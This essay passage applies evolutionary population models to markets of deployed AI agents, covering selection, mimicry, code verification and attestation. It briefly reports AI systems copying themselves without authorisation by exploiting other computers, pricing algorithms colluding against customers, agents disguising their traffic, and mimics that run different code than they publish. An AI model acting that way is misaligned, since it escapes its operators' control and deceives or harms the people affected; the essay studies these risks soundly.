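Self-copying machine code spreads without anyone's help, but deployed AI agents spread because people install them. Such an agent is usually a language model that can browse, buy or write software for its user. Evolution is still a reasonable comparison, according to Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. They compare training a model to the development of a single organism. Developers, consumers and regulators then influence which models people use, copy or ban, which is more like natural selection. (Calculations are again original unless they carry someone's name.)

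The case for the models is that this kind of selection can happen without anyone intending it. If an agent gets its users better results, more people adopt it and other developers imitate it, even if nobody knows why it does well. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* with 20 agents that answered arithmetic questions. All ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a reworded copy of a successful agent's prompt.

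In one market, agents paid heavy fines for wrong answers, and their accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In the other, agents received the same fee for any answer but paid for every token (roughly, a piece of a word) they wrote. Their output fell by about half, and their accuracy fell to 10%. One of the surviving prompts included the line "Silence is mandatory". Neither the agents nor the model that reworded the prompts had access to the payment rules.

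The case against applying population models to deployed AI agents is that a few companies decide what most agents run and can change it overnight. Customers also rarely choose an agent for how it treats other agents, and copies of one AI model tend to succeed or fail together. These facts affect some of the population models' assumptions much more than others.

### Adoption in proportion to payoff

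The replicator equation ties growth to payoff, which among deployed agents would mean users switching to whichever agent serves them best. *State of AI* (2026) analyses such choices on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, with data up to late 2025. It finds that a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5–0.7% more use. The comparison is across models, so it may understate the effect of price if the cheaper ones are also weaker. But expensive models were among the most used, which suggests ability matters a great deal.

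Users also switch models quickly. Even in two unusually loyal groups, who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, only about 40% remained by the fifth month. Selection among models can therefore be fast, but it may have little effect on how agents treat each other if it depends mainly on price and ability.

For example, suppose firms use software agents to buy supplies, and two agents sometimes pool an order to get a bulk discount. Either can back out after the other has committed, so they face a prisoner's dilemma. One product behaves like FairBot and has 10% of the market, and the other behaves like DefectBot and has the rest. A product's score gives 5% weight to its average payoff in these dilemmas and 95% to other qualities, such as price and speed. Both products score 1 on the other qualities. Each quarter, their market shares change in proportion to their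 scores.

At a share of 10%, the FairBot product averages 1.2 in the dilemmas and its rival averages 1. The FairBot product's total score is 0.05 × 1.2 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.01, 1% higher than the rival's. The advantage grows as FairBots meet each other more often, but the product still needs about 104 quarters, or 26 years, to reach half the market. If the dilemmas made up the whole score, it would reach half the market in seven quarters.

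A small difference in the other qualities can reverse the outcome. If the rival is 2% better on them, the FairBot product loses customers unless it already has more than 19% of the market. If the rival is 11% better, the FairBot product loses customers whatever its market share.

The intensity of selection is how strongly payoffs affect whom people copy. *Trust or Check?* (2026), a model of users' trust in AI systems, represents it by a number β. At β = 0, people imitate each other at random. When β is large, they almost always copy whoever is doing better. Willis and colleagues set β to 1 in their simulation of 512 users, with payoffs scaled to run from 0 to 1. A user with the worst possible payoff who meets one with the best then copies that user 73% of the time. If those payoffs made up only 5% of what users compared, the figure would be 51%, which is close to chance.

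Nobody has measured the 5%, and in some markets the true figure may be much higher. Hammond and colleagues describe German petrol stations, which began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Adoption raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% in non-monopoly markets overall. Hammond and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the algorithms learned to collude. A station's owner presumably buys such an algorithm to increase profits, so most of its value may come from cooperating with a rival's algorithm at drivers' expense.

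Cooperation can also change quickly when selection acts on something else. In the second arithmetic market, only tokens had a price, but accuracy collapsed because agents that wrote less also reasoned less. Across the 1,751 agents in the experiment, Pilgrim and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between accuracy and tokens used. Reading another agent's code also uses tokens, so a market that charges for tokens could favour agents that skip reading it, even if customers ignored how agents treat each other.

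### Random pairing

The models usually draw both players at random from one population, but many markets have two sides. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), an open-source environment for studying trade between agents, starts from platforms such as Amazon, where consumers deal with businesses. If each side uses its own kind of agent, a rare FairBot among the buyers has an advantage only if some of the sellers are FairBots too. A CliqueBot among the buyers would never cooperate, because it would never meet an exact copy of itself. Strategies that test the other agent's behaviour don't need an exact copy to cooperate.

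Agents may also be able to choose their partners. In *BazaarBench* (2026), a simulated second-hand market, agents can browse, message other users, negotiate and rate transactions. If cooperators find each other this way, they may not need to read code.

Suppose a fraction r of an agent's encounters are with its own kind and the rest are random. A few CooperateBots among DefectBots earn about 3r each, while the DefectBots earn about 1, so the CooperateBots spread if r is above one third. In a population of CooperateBots, a rare DefectBot earns r × 1 + (1 − r) × 5 = 5 − 4r. If r is above one half, this is less than the 3 that the CooperateBots earn. A platform that mostly matched customers of the same product could therefore protect even agents that always cooperate.

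### Rare, undirected mutation

In most of the models, new strategies appear rarely and without regard to whether they will succeed. Boudry and Friederich (2025) point out in *The Selfish Machine* that AI developers, by contrast, can partly predict what a change will do and often replace whole designs. GPT-5, for example, did not arise from GPT-4 making slightly different copies of itself. They add that companies borrow ideas from each other so freely that lines of descent mix, which leaves natural selection explaining less.

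The models in this literature can largely handle borrowing, because imitation can replace inheritance, as it does for Levine and Pesendorfer's players. Problems are more likely when developers borrow only part of a strategy. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examined 30 prominent agents and found that 20 support the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Shared tools make it easy to copy one component without the rest. A developer who copied a group's recognition signal but not its rule for cooperating would create a mimic.

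Deliberate replacement matters more, because a company that runs the whole faulty clique from the earlier example can switch every program to better code with a single release, whereas random mutation could take millions of years to displace it. Lock-in can still last when a clique spans several companies, because each has to switch separately.

A single release can also remove a population's protection. Suppose a FairBot product has 60% of the market, and its developer drops the check to save computing time. The share of CooperateBots jumps from zero to 60% without drift, passing the threshold of one half at which DefectBots can invade. Testing may not reveal the problem, because the product behaves the same with or without the check if the tests include no defectors. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, warn that developers can evaluate increasingly complex systems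 only by their behaviour and may therefore miss rare failures.

Releases don't reach everyone at the same time, either. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) counts internet-exposed servers that run Ollama, a program for hosting language models on one's own hardware. From October 2025, a version from 2024 ranked second or third every month among the versions observed. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) also finds old and new versions of open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) in use side by side. It suggests that customers may keep a version they have already tested and tuned their prompts for, but its data come from one point in time and can't confirm this. Such a mixture would divide a population of CliqueBots into rival cliques.

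### A fixed set of strategies

Some population models allow no new strategies, whereas language models can write new programs at any time. The replicator equation covers only selection among existing variants. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes such selection from two other processes. In one, later models inherit what earlier ones have learned, and in the other, agents decide for themselves where to search for improvements.

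New models can also change the payoffs. An agent that negotiates better may get more from the same partner, and one that reads code better may discover that an apparent cooperator is a defector. An accurate payoff table may therefore soon be out of date.

Researchers also disagree about whether people or blind selection will determine which agents spread. Müller and colleagues argued that sharing open weights and agent templates makes AI development resemble an ecosystem more than breeding, because many people can easily copy and modify systems. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that many selectors with different aims are still breeders, like the farmers who developed medieval crops. Müller and colleagues answer that AI systems have already exploited weaknesses in other computers to copy themselves without authorisation, although they don't attribute this to evolution.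 If such copying became common, deployed agents would more closely resemble the self-replicating machine code.

Population models can describe either situation, but the payoffs have to include whatever the selectors value. If PrudentBot's developer withdrew it because exploiting other people's agents brought bad publicity, the points it earned from exploitation would not help it spread.

### Many independent individuals

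Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents rely on just three families of models: GPT, Claude and Gemini. A market with a million agents may therefore contain far fewer than a million independent strategies. Chance events in individual encounters largely average out across so many copies, but the effects of a few developers' decisions do not. Drift calculations based on the number of copies do not account for those decisions.

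*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) treats the deployed instances of a model family as one lineage and assumes that a common state of the environment affects its selection. Such shared luck can determine whether a type of agent grows or shrinks, even when it doesn't change the average payoff. Suppose a type grows by 50% in a good quarter and shrinks by 40% in an equally likely bad one. If each copy has good and bad quarters independently, a large population grows by about 5% per quarter. If all the copies have the same luck, one good and one bad quarter leave the type at 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of its original size, so it shrinks by about 5% per quarter in the long run.

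Copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes, so code that fools one copy of the model behind a FairBot product will probably fool most of the others. A defector that includes this code can exploit nearly every agent of that type, even if the model classifies 99% of other programs correctly.

Copies that serve a common goal may not face a prisoner's dilemma. Duclaux and colleagues mention reports on the recent incidents involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some agents ended their own runs to obtain information for others, which seemed irrational for each agent individually. Selection can favor such a sacrifice if it acts on the success of the whole family. Copies of one model that negotiate for competing firms are in a different position, because one copy's gain may be a loss for the other's user.

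### What agents can verify about each other

Program games assume that each program can read the code that its opponent will actually run. Duclaux and colleagues call this a strong assumption and try to relax it with transparency thresholds. Agents may only be able to query each other from outside, or may know only that they share a base model.

Staufer and colleagues examined 30 agents, of which 23 were entirely closed. The other seven publish their framework or harness, the program around the model that sends it instructions and carries out its actions. If the harness calls a closed model, reading the harness can reveal the model's inputs but not its outputs. The code alone then can't provide the proof FairBot requires that the agent will cooperate.

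Open weights make an agent easier to predict because an opponent can run the same model. To predict a particular move, the opponent also needs the agent's system prompt, the information the agent has and the settings that control random choices. Even then, it may have to run the model several times, as the simulators in the 2013 contest should have done with programs that chose moves at random.

Published code may also differ from the code that runs. An owner could publish FairBot and run DefectBot, which would make the agent a perfect mimic. Suppose counterparts discover the switch with probability v and then defect. In a population of FairBots, the mimic earns 5 − 4v on average, so it can invade unless they discover the switch at least half the time. A mismatch can also be innocent, as when someone reads the latest version of a program but the server still runs an old one.

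One answer is remote attestation, in which a processor with suitable hardware computes a short fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs that fingerprint with a protected key. Another agent can check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of the published code. This works only if everyone who builds the published code gets exactly the same file.

Attestation has limits:

- Both sides have to trust the processor's manufacturer and the security of its key.
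- The fingerprint covers only what the processor measured. If the agent loads its instructions later or calls a model on another computer, those can change without affecting it.
- A fingerprint without readable code is enough for a test like CliqueBot's but not for FairBot's.
- The owner can still act outside the program. A firm's agent might honestly agree to pool an order, after which an employee cancels it by phone.

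Proof of origin is easier to provide but reveals less. Staufer and colleagues found that only one of the 30 agents, ChatGPT Agent, signs its web requests so that websites can check where they came from. A group of agents could choose to cooperate only with partners that sign this way, and outsiders could not forge the signature. But the signature would be valid whether a user had told the agent to honour a deal or to break it. For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI, and six explicitly make their traffic look like that of an ordinary Chrome browser.

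Past behaviour is often the only evidence left about an agent's strategy. Agents can learn from ratings without seeing any code, but, as in the repeated game, different strategies can produce the same past moves. Ratings can also become outdated. If a developer replaces the model but keeps the product's name, a model that defects may keep the rating earned by one that cooperated.

### Data that would test the models

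The most useful data would record each agent's market share over time and its payoffs against each type of opponent. It would also need to include price and general ability, since these could explain most of the changes in share. A correlation between growth and cooperation would not be enough to show that cooperation causes growth, because more capable models may be better at cooperating as well as at other tasks.

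A more specific prediction is that an agent's growth depends on the current mix of opponents. An agent that exploits naive cooperators should lose its advantage as they disappear, even if its price and ability stay the same. An agent that cooperates conditionally should do better as compatible agents become more common. If market shares showed no such pattern, the payoff tables would be of little use in explaining adoption.

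Weak selection would make these effects hard to detect. In the procurement example, the FairBot product starts with a 1% advantage. If differences in the other qualities vary by about 5% at random each quarter, it would take roughly 90 quarters of data from one market to distinguish that advantage from chance. One quarter of data from 90 markets would also be enough if their random changes were independent, but those changes probably would not be independent if all the markets used the same few models.

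The data should also show where new strategies came from, including which prompts and tools developers copied and when a release changed many agents at once. Pilgrim and colleagues ran a third set of populations in which they randomly chose the agents to be replaced and their parents. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%, although with only ten runs the rise was not statistically significant. It may have occurred because the model tends to write more careful prompts whenever it rewords them. Without a comparison that uses random selection, researchers could mistake the effects of rewording for the effects of selection.

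Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, ask for a related measurement. They want regulators to have a reproducible way to decide when an AI deployment has become evolvable enough to need controls on copying or selection. Market data could show whether differences between agents persist from one version to the next and affect which versions spread.

Marketplace operators are best placed to collect all this because they can see both sides of a transaction. They would need to know each agent's model, version and instructions, which many developers don't disclose. They could also match some agents at random and let others choose their partners, to find out whether an agent does well because of how it treats its partners or how it picks them.
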